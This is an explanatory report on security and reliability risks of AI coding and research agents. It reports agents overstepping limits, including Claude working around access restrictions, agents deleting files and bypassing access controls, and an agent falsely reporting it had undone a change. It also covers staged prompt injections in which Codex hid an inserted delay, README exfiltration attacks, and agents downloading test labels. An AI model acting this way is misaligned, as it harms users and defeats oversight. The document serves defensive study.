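Even a real package can be a poor choice if the agent picks an old version. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from both agents and people across 2,807 GitHub repositories. For each package that a pull request added or updated, the researchers checked whether the version had a vulnerability that was already public at the time.

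| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a patched version was available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of these, the fix needed a major version upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed by all changes | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose vulnerable versions about one and a half times as often as people did, and their choices were harder to repair because the fix more often required a major upgrade, which can break existing code. Agents also introduced slightly more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed three times as many as they introduced. Singla and colleagues caution that agents and people may have been doing different work. For instance, if maintainers kept security upgrades for themselves, people would fix more vulnerabilities for that reason alone.

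*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, examined the versions that models write beside their imports and also found that known vulnerabilities were common. The models favoured old releases. Their median choice came out 9 to 31 months before their training data ended, and 75% of the versions they gave for requests, a popular web library, were the same release. Wang and colleagues suggest that older releases appear more often in training data. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before training ended, but telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference. Supplying suitable versions from outside the model reduced the problem substantially.

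The study's main result was that 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks included a known vulnerability, but this overstates the effect of the models' own version choices. If a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the latest release, which sometimes had known vulnerabilities. When GPT-5.4 wrote a separate requirements file, it gave versions for only 6.45% of packages, yet 28.1% of its tasks still included a vulnerable package. The figure rose to 46.2% when it wrote versions beside its imports, so its version choices did add considerable risk.

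These rates are far above the 2.46% that Singla and colleagues found, partly because they are measured per task, and a task can involve several packages. Agents that work in an existing project can also see which versions it already uses. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that 75.0% of the new dependencies that agents added had a version constraint, though only 1.3% of pull requests added a new dependency.

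Agents can also get outdated dependencies from the skills they load. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found 1,555 skills that depended on a dependency version with a known vulnerability. These were 3.2% of all skills examined, but about half of those whose dependencies could be traced to specific versions. In 78.3% of the vulnerable skills, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill.

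### How research software by people compares

People's research code is often hard to run too. Matter cites a study of the Harvard Dataverse archive in which only 25% of files in R, a statistical language, ran successfully on the first attempt. Published notebooks rarely document their external dependencies. Comparing these results with the 68.3% of agents' projects that ran as delivered would be unfair to people, because the archived files were written for real studies on other machines, whereas the agents had just written small projects with explicit instructions to make them reproducible.

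People also declare packages they don't need. Vangala and Malik cite a study that found that 75.1% of the packages in Java's main registry had at least one unused dependency. The measurements show that agents often start from incomplete instructions and may fill the gaps differently each time but, given the Java result, they don't show that agents are generally worse than people at managing dependencies.

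Research projects also publish little that would help an agent check its choices. In an earlier audit of 30 projects in high-performance and quantum computing, Shan found two with signed releases, one with a build attestation and none with a software bill of materials. Agents would usually find no such trust signals even if they routinely read them, and Shan's later experiment suggests they don't.

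### What records of a run capture and miss

Because an agent may choose different software next time, a researcher needs a record of what this run used. Each common type of record covers only part of it:

| Record | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file | Packages for one language, usually with versions and hashes | System libraries, remote services and the model |
| Software bill of materials | The components in a piece of software | Components absent from the files used to compile the list |
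| Container image | Packages and system libraries | Which of them the program used, and anything it reached over the network |
| Trace of a run | Files the program opened | Code that did not run this time, and libraries built into the program |
| Provenance record | Inputs, outputs, prompts, responses and the links between steps | Steps that nobody set up for recording, and the hosted model itself |

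System libraries are shared components of the operating system, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. In the Vangala and Malik tests, 28 of Claude Code's 32 first-attempt failures in C++ happened because it assumed such a library was already installed. It fixed all 28 after seeing the error. Some Python packages also need system libraries, and if an agent installs one through the operating system's package manager, the Python lock file won't record it.

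In JavaScript, about 49% of the packages that agents declared were never loaded, and about 62% of the packages that ran were not declared. Vangala and Malik warn that a security scan based on a bill of materials built from these declarations would miss code that runs. A scan of the installed packages would catch most of that code, so researchers should compile the bill of materials from the finished environment.

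Provenance records explain how a result came about. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends a general standard for these records to cover agents. Its software records each tool's inputs and outputs, along with any model's prompt, response, name and settings, and links them so that a researcher can trace a result back to the data and decisions behind it. The paper demonstrates the design on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about one layer affects the next, so an early mistake can spread. The live connection to the printer's sensors was still under development. The first version described the agent itself only by name and identifier, although the design allows for details such as the version of each tool.

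Remote services are harder to preserve. Fourteen of the 300 projects in the 2025 study ran but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully. A hosted model is also a remote service, and Shan notes that providers can update or retire one at any time. A provenance record can preserve the model's name and its answers, so a colleague can see why the agent chose a package. But if the provider has withdrawn the model, the colleague can't run it again to see whether it would make the same choice.

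## Demonstrations and incidents in deployed tools

The experiments described so far used material that researchers had planted. Public reports about deployed products give some idea of what attackers have done, but the same headline could describe a staged attack or a real one. In a demonstration, researchers attack a product under conditions they control. In a disclosure, they tell a company about a flaw in its product, ideally before anyone exploits it. In a compromise, an attacker reaches real users, so only reports of compromises can document harm from an attack. Agents also do damage without being attacked, as companies and users have reported.

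### Staged attacks on science and coding agents

*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, February 2025) describes early attacks on science agents, including PaperQA, which answers questions from scientific documents, and ChemCrow, which plans chemical syntheses. The researchers built a database of more than 10,000 documents containing chemical procedures and added a false one supposedly giving the best way to make a well-known compound. When they asked PaperQA for the best method, it retrieved the false document in all 100 trials. In the ChemCrow attack, a request for a pharmaceutical compound produced instructions for a dangerous substance.

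Nobody carried out the procedures, so there is no documented harm. The perfect retrieval score was also partly due to the design, because the planted document's description used the same terms as the question. The database belonged to the researchers, so the result doesn't show how easily a false document could enter a public archive or how often an agent would find it there.

Li and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer, on a fake shopping site. The agent gave away credit card details in all 10 trials when it reached the site through a Reddit post, but the attack failed all 10 times when the researchers sent it there directly. They attribute the difference to the agent's trust in an established platform. If agents trust preprint servers and data repositories in the same way, a false document there could be more likely to mislead them than one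 on an unknown website.

*Friendly Fire* (2026), a paper from the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed that an agent asked to examine an unfamiliar package as a precaution can end up running harmful code. The researchers added a malicious program to a copy of geopy, a Python library that converts addresses into coordinates. They disguised the program as part of the project's security checker and edited the README to recommend the checker. Nothing in geopy's own code used the program, so an ordinary user of the library would not have triggered it.

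The researchers then asked Claude Code and Codex to perform security testing on the copy. Both ran in modes where a classifier, rather than the user, approves most commands. The agents read the README, examined the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking. The researchers had designed the attack for Claude Code, where it worked with three Claude models, but it also worked on Codex with GPT-5.5. When they asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained a prompt injection, neither model found one.

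One of the three Claude models was Opus 4.8, the model that sometimes inspected packages before installing them in Bagmar and Saraf's tests. The AI Now researchers had prepared their files to pass that kind of inspection. Their request may also have helped the attack. AI Now describes the task as only reviewing the code, but the request's phrase "security testing" gives an agent a good reason to run a security checker. The agent might have acted differently if asked only to read the files.

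The demonstration affected no outside users because the altered copy existed only on the researchers' machines. AI Now uses the result to argue against government and industry plans to rely on AI for cyber defence. It regards the weakness as inherent to current models and recommends that users and organisations take strict precautions.

An attack can also start in a package and spread to the agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test on Codex by the company's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team wrote a malicious library for the programming language Go and included it in a small project. The user asked Codex only to change the greeting that the program printed.

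When Codex built the project, one of its libraries recognised the Codex environment and overwrote AGENTS.md, a file in which developers leave standing instructions for coding agents. Following the new instructions, Codex added a five-minute delay to the program and left it out of its description of the change. Codex also added a code comment to ask any model summarising the code not to mention the delay, and the summary omitted it.

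NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attacker's code was already running before the agent read anything.

In NVIDIA's test, however, the library ran in an isolated environment, and the agent had no internet access. The attacker redirected the agent to put an edit into a proposed change to the project's permanent code, where it could outlast that environment. A reviewer who read the edited lines would have seen the delay. Codex also never changed the greeting, which would have given the user another reason to look. In a research script, an attacker could choose a less conspicuous edit, such as a slightly different constant.

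Attackers can also reach agents through debugging. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack that sends false error reports to Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from running programs. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a project's public key, which websites display by design. When a developer asks an agent to fix the latest errors, the agent may treat the attacker's advice as Sentry's own. Choi and colleagues tested a similar method that used forged data fields.

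### Flaws disclosed to the companies

Coding agents can install plugins, add-ons that supply extra tools or instructions. To keep a plugin's owner from changing it after a review, a marketplace pins it to a commit hash, a string that identifies one snapshot of the code. On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not enforce these pins.

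Each agent requested the pinned snapshot but never checked what it had installed. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could have served different code, and the agent would still have recorded a clean installation of the reviewed version. The agents had the expected value but, unlike pip in its hash-checking mode, did not compare the download against it.

Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reports that one added line of code can fix the flaw by comparing the installed snapshot with the pin and stopping if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September. Microsoft had not released one for Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

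AIR calls the Plugin4Shell attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything when it happens. But the victim must already have a plugin from a marketplace, and the attacker must control that plugin's repository. AIR had earlier reported that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, which suggests that the second condition is realistic. That finding also undercuts AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem.

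For a research group, the flaw would also have corrupted the record of a run. A provenance log that copied the plugin's version from the agent would list the reviewed snapshot, even if the analysis had used something else. A colleague who later installed that snapshot might get a different result and not know why.

ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that the security company Wiz found a flaw, GhostApproval, in six products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Amazon Q Developer. A malicious repository can contain a symbolic link, which looks like an ordinary file but points to another location, so an agent that seems to be working inside its permitted folder can reach files outside it. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Supercomputing centres that rely on restricting an agent's file writes to one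 directory need the harness to check where each file path actually points.

*Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports on flaws that the security company Novee presented at a conference in August. The flaws affected coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that run in automated GitHub workflows. A stranger could compromise such a workflow by writing a single issue, and the possible consequences included stolen credentials. Research software projects that let an agent answer public bug reports are exposed in the same way.

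### Packages and extensions that attackers altered

Attackers reached machine-learning researchers through software dependencies before coding agents became common. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. Test versions of the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch needed a package of that name from PyTorch's own registry, but pip installed the PyPI copy instead. The PyTorch team warned that the malicious package collected data from Linux machines, including SSH keys, and sent it to an outside server. The team renamed the genuine dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. Bagmar and Saraf's private-registry test in 2026 relied on much the same confusion between two package sources.

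In December 2024, attackers broke into the automated build process of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, and published releases that used people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. The malicious releases appeared under the correct package name in the correct registry. The maintainers withdrew them and published clean ones. The attack did not depend on a language model.

AI Now cites two more such attacks from 2026. In April, attackers seeking credentials compromised Lightning, a library that researchers use to train PyTorch models. In May, an attack called Megalodon altered more than 5,500 GitHub repositories. Megalodon is more worrying for the reproduction task, because researchers usually assume that the original authors wrote what is in their repository.

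On 29 October 2026, an attacker used the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, to distribute a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the marketplace distributed the copy for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users were affected. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a summary by the news site anoni.net, adds that the malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so some users could have received the code without choosing to install anything.

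The extension sent the attacker the computer's name, the username, the public IP address and the email address in the user's Git settings. It also sent the names, but not the values, of environment variables, which often hold credentials. It then tried to install the attacker's SSH key and open a connection through which the attacker could log in. Cursor says this step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines. Even on those machines, the key and the scripts that kept retrying the connection remained after a newer version of the extension was installed.

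Cursor withdrew the tampered copy, temporarily shut the marketplace, replaced its security keys and rebuilt the service. It also got the hosting provider to take the attacker's server offline. By 2 November, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had explained how the attacker published under Anthropic's verified account. An Anthropic employee wrote that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace and that Anthropic's systems were not compromised.

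This was an ordinary supply-chain attack that did not involve the model. The dependency was the agent itself, which a project's lock file would not list. Cursor named only Windows and macOS as affected, but the security company Phorion and the news site Ars Technica reported that the malicious code also had parts written for Linux, the system most research clusters use.

### Planted instructions outside the laboratory

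Real attacks that depend on an agent following instructions in text are harder to find in the public record. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* describes one that Forever Security reported on 22 October 2026. Forever found an AGENTS.md file, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines, in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. It instructed Codex to change its settings, connect to a tool server chosen by the attacker and install a malicious npm package.

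Forever's product blocked the package before installation, and npm later removed it from the registry. The researchers did not know how the file had reached the folder, but noted that a website can place a file there without asking. Codex reads such a file only in folders it trusts, and the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. A researcher could easily meet that condition by running an agent there to work on newly downloaded papers and datasets.

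Forever then reproduced the attack in an isolated environment, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious one. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which followed it in about half of the tests and redirected its connection to a server they controlled. These rates come from tests, and the incident on the customer's machine shows only that someone had tried the attack and that it got as far as an attempted installation. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow the instruction files in a trusted folder.

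The person who plants an instruction may be the software's legitimate author. In May 2026, according to AI Now, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an undisclosed instruction for coding agents to delete the code and tests that used jqwik. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, while other agents did not. Trust signals such as a release signature would not have helped, because the signature would have come from the person the user expected.

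### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers cases where nobody had planted anything. The company sorted them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- it worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
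- it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies. It withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

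Cases like those involving restricted data could easily occur in research. Many archives make users register, pay or sign an agreement before they download a dataset. An agent told to obtain the data might treat that requirement as a technical fault to fix, like a broken file path. The researcher could then unknowingly hold data in breach of the archive's terms.

Anthropic regards these cases as much less serious than the four described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), where Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, the evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models therefore had reason to think their targets were imaginary.

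Anthropic's search for such cases shows how easy they are to miss. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude reviewed in more detail, and found nothing else of similar severity. Few universities could search their agents' activity on a similar scale, even if they kept the logs.

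In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues that users had reported on the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary work. The researchers rated 326 of the failures high or critical in severity and counted how many of 185 earlier papers had addressed each type. An incident can appear under more than one type.

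| Type of failure | Incidents (of 547) | Earlier papers (of 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction or limit | 221 | 2 |
| Deleted code, data or system files | 134 | 0 |
| Bypassed access controls | 100 | 0 |
| Reported work or checks without evidence of having done them | 86 | 0 |
| Broke the computing environment | 24 | 0 |
| Invented a package | 1 | 6 |
| Used a vulnerable or outdated dependency | 0 | 1 |

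In one case, a user told the agent to add new code and leave existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely reported that it had undone the change. It also added a software library without checking that the library would work in production, and the system crashed. In another case, an agent set up an expensive cloud database for a 35-megabyte dataset. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

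The last two rows of the table need careful reading. Singla and colleagues found that agents do choose vulnerable versions, so the zero doesn't show that this never happens. People report failures they notice, and they notice a missing file or a crashed server much sooner than a vulnerable package, which usually still works. For the same reason, an issue tracker would probably contain few complaints about a silently altered analysis.

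Bug fixing and setup or configuration accounted for over 65% of the incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that these tasks are risky because they let the agent change files and settings. That is plausible, but the study includes only failures, and they acknowledge that it can't give a failure rate for any task. These may just be the tasks people most often give coding agents. Many of the incidents also come from a few popular tools such as Claude Code, which may reflect how many people use them. Researchers still have reason to take these failures seriously, because reproduction tasks consist mostly of setting up an environment and repairing old code.

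### How little of this comes from research

Hardly any of these cases occurred in a research pipeline. The attacks on PaperQA and ChemCrow targeted science agents, but used documents and questions that the attackers had written. The Torchtriton, Ultralytics and Lightning incidents were real compromises of software that researchers use, but the accounts describe stolen data, credentials and computing power rather than altered findings. Most of the other cases involve software developers. No case includes a documented scientific result that changed because an agent followed planted text.

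The companies that supply much of this evidence also decide what to publish, and many sell protection against the problem. AIR states in its disclosure that customers of its marketplace and filter were unaffected. Forever's report features an attack that its product stopped, and NVIDIA's recommended precautions include two of its own tools. Their technical findings can still be correct, and the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support AIR's findings. But a security company has little reason to write about an agent that ignored its attack, so the number of published successes doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

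The record of incidents is probably also biased towards harm that leaves a trace. After the October compromise, Cursor could give its users a short test that searched their machines for the attacker's key, but a research group has no such test for rows that an agent silently dropped from a dataset.

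## Leaks of confidential data and of test data

A leak can be as hard to notice as a silently dropped row, because the data is copied and the original stays in place. Confidential data and test data can both leak during a run that looks normal, with or without an attacker.

### How private data leaves through a permitted channel

Suppose the dataset download fails in the reproduction task. To find out why, the agent prints the session's environment variables, one of which holds the researcher's access token for the archive. The agent's next query sends this output to the model provider, so the token leaves the university even though nobody attacked the agent.

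The agent can also send anything else it reads to the model provider. If it opens the first rows of a patient table to check the column names, it sends those rows too. A firewall can't easily distinguish this from ordinary use, because encryption hides the contents of the request and the agent can't work without access to the provider's address.

Whether sending data to a model provider counts as a leak depends on the research group's data agreements. An agreement may let a particular provider process a project's data, or it may forbid sending the data to any outside server. If one researcher's account has access to projects under both kinds of agreement, an agent searching for a missing file can include lines from the restricted project in a request made for the other.

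A group can avoid sending confidential data to a model provider by running the language model on its own machines. *Agentomics* (Martinek, Gariboldi et al., 2026) describes a system that develops machine-learning models for biomedical data. The system supports local language models because the law may restrict the sharing of such data. However, all the paper's experiments used a hosted OpenAI model, so they don't show how well the system works with a local one.

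Credentials are easier to protect because the agent rarely needs to see them. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend that the server behind a data tool handle authentication. The agent then requests a dataset by name, and the access token never enters its context.

### Documentation that asks for private files

An attacker can also get the agent to send data to a server they choose. *You Told Me to Do It* measured how often instructions in project documentation cause this. The researchers collected 500 README files from GitHub projects in five programming languages and added a malicious instruction to the setup or requirements section of each. They gave the files to Claude Computer Use, an agent running Sonnet 3.7 with access to a terminal, files and the network. An attack counted as a success only if the private data reached an outside server that the researchers controlled.

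The attack succeeded in up to 85% of runs. Direct commands worked better than suggestions, which the agent more often treated as optional. Success also varied by channel. In a small comparison with seven runs per condition, an instruction to upload the file succeeded six times, while an instruction to email it succeeded once.

When the researchers moved the upload instruction to a page one or two links away from the README, the attack succeeded in all seven runs. At four or five links, it succeeded in three runs. The paper suggests limiting agents to one level of links, but attackers could still use the README and the first linked page, which are two of the most effective places for the instruction.

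The evidence for other systems is weaker. In 46% to 79% of simulated tests, four other models called a function that would have leaked data, but no real file left the machine. OpenDevin, another agent, found the right file and issued the command to copy it out, but the command failed because the agent's sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The paper calls this a gap in capability rather than security, although the sandbox did keep the file from leaking.

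People did not notice the attack either. Fifteen participants each reviewed three README files, and none identified the added instructions as suspicious. The researchers had asked them to look for unclear or incomplete passages, so the result applies to ordinary reading, not to a security review.

The researchers also tested 12 rule-based scanners and six language models as detectors. Eight of the scanners found nothing. Three flagged at least 90% of the altered files but also 70% to 90% of the unaltered ones, because normal installation guides contain commands and web addresses too. The remaining scanner, designed to detect prompt injection, flagged 30% of the altered files and 30% of the unaltered ones.

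Some language models detected the injected instruction better than the paper's summary suggests. GPT-4o and o3 each flagged 90% of files that contained the instruction directly and none of the unaltered files. When the instruction was behind a link, GPT-4o's rate fell to 30% and o3's to 10%. The models were asked only whether the README was safe, so they might catch more if they checked each linked page before the agent read it. All the models in the study are now old, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

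### Hardening an application before release

Developers can also look for leaks before they release an agent application. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that searches an application's source code for routes from private data to an output. A language model then rewrites prompts, restricts tools and removes unneeded data along those routes. The pipeline tests the revised application with both attacks and ordinary tasks, and uses any failures to revise it again, for up to ten cycles.

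Shukla and colleagues tried this on five applications running GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used four types of attack: direct requests for the data, simple jailbreaks, attempts to override the application's instructions, and appeals to urgency or high stakes. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of ordinary tasks the application completed after hardening.

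| Application | Jailbreak, before | Override, before | Pressure, before | Pressure, after | Ordinary tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 0.0 | 15.3 | 34.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| HR assistant | 6.5 | 22.2 | 51.0 | 0.0 | 76.9 |
| Candidate hiring | 0.0 | 11.4 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 97.1 |
| Network monitor | 10.3 | 13.2 | 58.4 | 7.4 | 91.0 |
| Trip planner | 7.2 | 18.9 | 44.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

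Direct requests never worked, even before hardening. Afterwards, the only attacks that still succeeded were the pressure attacks on the network monitor.

The paper's abstract reports a 91% reduction in leaks under pressure. That figure comes from the network monitor alone and compares 7.4% with 81.9%, the sum of the application's success rates for the different types of attack. This sum is not a meaningful rate because the rates come from separate sets of attacks. For the pressure attacks, success fell from 58.4% to 7.4%, a reduction of 87%.

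The zeros in the table also call for some caution, because the pipeline selects for a low final rate by revising an application until its own attacks stop working or it runs out of cycles. The AgentDojo benchmark is a more independent test, since other researchers wrote its attacks. On that benchmark, resistance to attack rose from 66.7% with the built-in defence to 74.1% with hardening, so about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Usefulness improved more, with agents under attack completing 72.2% of their tasks instead of 37.0%.

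Hardening can also block legitimate work. The HR assistant completed all its ordinary tasks before hardening and 76.9% afterwards. It completed only 38.5% with a modified version of FIDES, a defence that uses labels to track confidential data.

None of the five applications does research, but the original HR assistant had a problem similar to that of an account that spans several projects. It could show one employee another's leave and bonus records because it didn't properly check who was allowed to see them. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that applications with several users need stronger access checks than their pipeline enforces.

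### How an agent reaches the answers without an attacker

Machine-learning researchers usually divide a dataset into three parts. The model learns from the training set, the researchers compare versions of it on the validation set, and they use the test set at the end to estimate how well the final model will handle new data. This estimate is fair only if the correct answers for the test set, called labels, did not influence the earlier steps.

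If the paper in the reproduction task describes such a model, the downloaded archive may hold all three sets in one folder. Without intending to cheat, an agent told to improve the model's accuracy could load every table it finds and train on them all. If it has internet access, it could also search for the dataset's name to understand a column and come across a page that lists the labels.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this problem in agents that search the web. A search may return URLs that reveal a benchmark's name or question identifiers. It may return the source material for a question, such as the article it was based on. Or it may return the answer itself, which the agent can simply copy. Finding the source article is often the purpose of a search in research, so a rule against the second level would be hard to apply outside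 a benchmark.

The result looks like success because the code runs without errors and produces the high score people hoped for. Repeating the analysis doesn't help, as Kuznetsov and colleagues point out, because a faithfully re-executed pipeline "reproduces its own bugs".

### Audits of automated research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two systems that carry out whole machine-learning studies, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, look at test labels during training. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would match only 80% or 70% of the test labels, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen them.

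Neither system accessed the test data during training, but each used test results to choose which of its experiments to report. The internal scoring mechanism that made this choice favoured experiments that did well on the test set, even when their training or validation results were weak.

A simple calculation shows why this inflates the score. Suppose a system tries 20 methods, each of which would classify 70% of new cases correctly. On a test set of 1,000 cases, chance alone gives each measured score a standard deviation of

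$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145,$$

or about 1.4 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 72.7%. A paper that reports only the winner will therefore overstate its accuracy by nearly three points, even though no method ever trained on a test label.

Reviewers would struggle to see this in the finished paper. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for such flaws, it was right 51% of the time when given only the paper and 74% when also given the run's logs and code.

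Queen, Ciucă and colleagues found a more direct leak in their own research system (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026). They gave the agent 555,501 protein variants from ProteinGym, a public benchmark, and set aside another 140,810 as a test set. They kept the test data out of the agent's workspace and instructed it to avoid them, but it downloaded test data from the internet.

A separate audit agent, which can read the complete record of a run, discovered this. It traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round when the download happened. The researchers restored the system's state from the end of round 5, tightened the sandbox and repeated the work from round 6. Later audits found no further access.

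Queen and colleagues also excluded Kosmos, another automated research system, from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. They now block their own system from the known sources of ProteinGym results, but it could still retrieve a copy from an unlisted address.

To measure how reliable such audits are, they took 50 claims from each of three systems' reports on another task and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 when given DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 when given only the report. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that had been altered with the share of altered claims that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

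The auditors did worse with the records of an ordinary coding agent. The agent had warned in its report that it used the same validation set both to choose a model and to evaluate it at the end, which can inflate the score as calculated above. The researchers removed this warning, and all three auditors that checked for it missed its removal. Evidence of the reuse was still in the records, but scattered across separate experiments. An auditor can check an altered number against the log but has nothing obvious to look up when a caveat is missing.

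In a small study, eight human reviewers had an hour to find errors in a paper with 36 planted ones. The four who could question an audit agent found 3.5 each on average, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and the code. The second group was not allowed any AI tools, so part of the gap may come from having any AI assistant at all. Even with the audit agent, reviewers missed about 90% of the errors.

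### Keeping the test set out of reach

Agentomics tries to prevent test-data leaks instead of finding them afterwards. Its agents never receive the test file, and they work in a container that can't change files on the host machine. If an agent splits the remaining data into training and validation sets, ordinary code checks that the two don't overlap. Ordinary code also calculates every score, so the system doesn't rely on scores reported by a language model. The system chooses its final model by validation score before the code runs that model on the test set.

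Martinek and colleagues ran Agentomics three times on each of 20 benchmarks and counted the run with the best test score. They report that it beat the best human-made model on 11 benchmarks by this measure, but by the average of the three runs it was ahead on only five. The agents never saw the test data, but picking the best run by its test score introduces the same bias that Luo and colleagues found in the two automated systems.

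Hiding the file also can't protect a test set that anyone can download. Six of the Agentomics benchmarks came from ProteinGym, and its agents can install packages, which normally requires network access. Martinek and colleagues state that the agents had no access to the test data, but DiscoveryAgent's download shows that hiding the local copy would not guarantee that. A model may also have memorised public test answers during training, which no sandbox can undo.

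### Where the remedies diverge

Both kinds of leak depend on access that is wider than the task requires. The agent can debug a download without seeing the token, and it can train a model without seeing the test labels. Removing both from its reach before the run would help in each case. Other measures often protect against only one kind of leak:

| Measure | Confidential data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
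| Block network traffic except to the model provider | Stops direct transfers to other servers, but the provider still receives what the agent reads | Stops downloads of public labels, but the agent can still read a test file inside the sandbox |
| Run the model locally | Keeps data off the provider's servers | No protection |
| Store the file outside the sandbox | Protects it if the agent has no other route to it | Protects the local copy, but not public copies or memorised answers |
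| Score the model with separate code | No protection | Keeps labels hidden, but repeated scores still reveal something about them |
| Keep a full record of the run | Can show what leaked, but may contain another copy of it | Can show which results to discard and repeat |

Some of the damage is also harder to undo. Queen and colleagues could return to an earlier state and repeat the affected work. A researcher can replace a leaked token but can't take back patient records that have reached someone else's server.

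Full records can make it easier to detect misuse of test data but harder to protect confidential data. Luo and colleagues want journals to require the logs and code of AI-generated research so that reviewers can check for such misuse. In the debugging example, the log would contain the researcher's access token and might contain rows from the patient table. The group would have to remove this confidential data before submitting the log, while keeping the evidence that reviewers need.

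## How far model training, filters and approval prompts help

Logs help a research group find out what went wrong, but stopping a planted instruction or a bad package beforehand depends mostly on judgement. The model may recognise the attack, a second model may screen what the agent reads or does, or the researcher may refuse a command. All of these reduce the risk, and the models themselves improved a great deal during 2026. But none works every time, and even occasional failures matter when an agent reads thousands of files.

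### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers train their models to give the developer's instructions more weight than the user's, and the user's more weight than text from a tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes strengthening this ranking with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-Red produces malicious instructions, and the model learns to resist them while still completing its legitimate task.

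OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect ones, in which third-party content contains the instruction. Direct attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 0.01% of the time and indirect attacks 0.21%. The gap was wider for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for which TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones.

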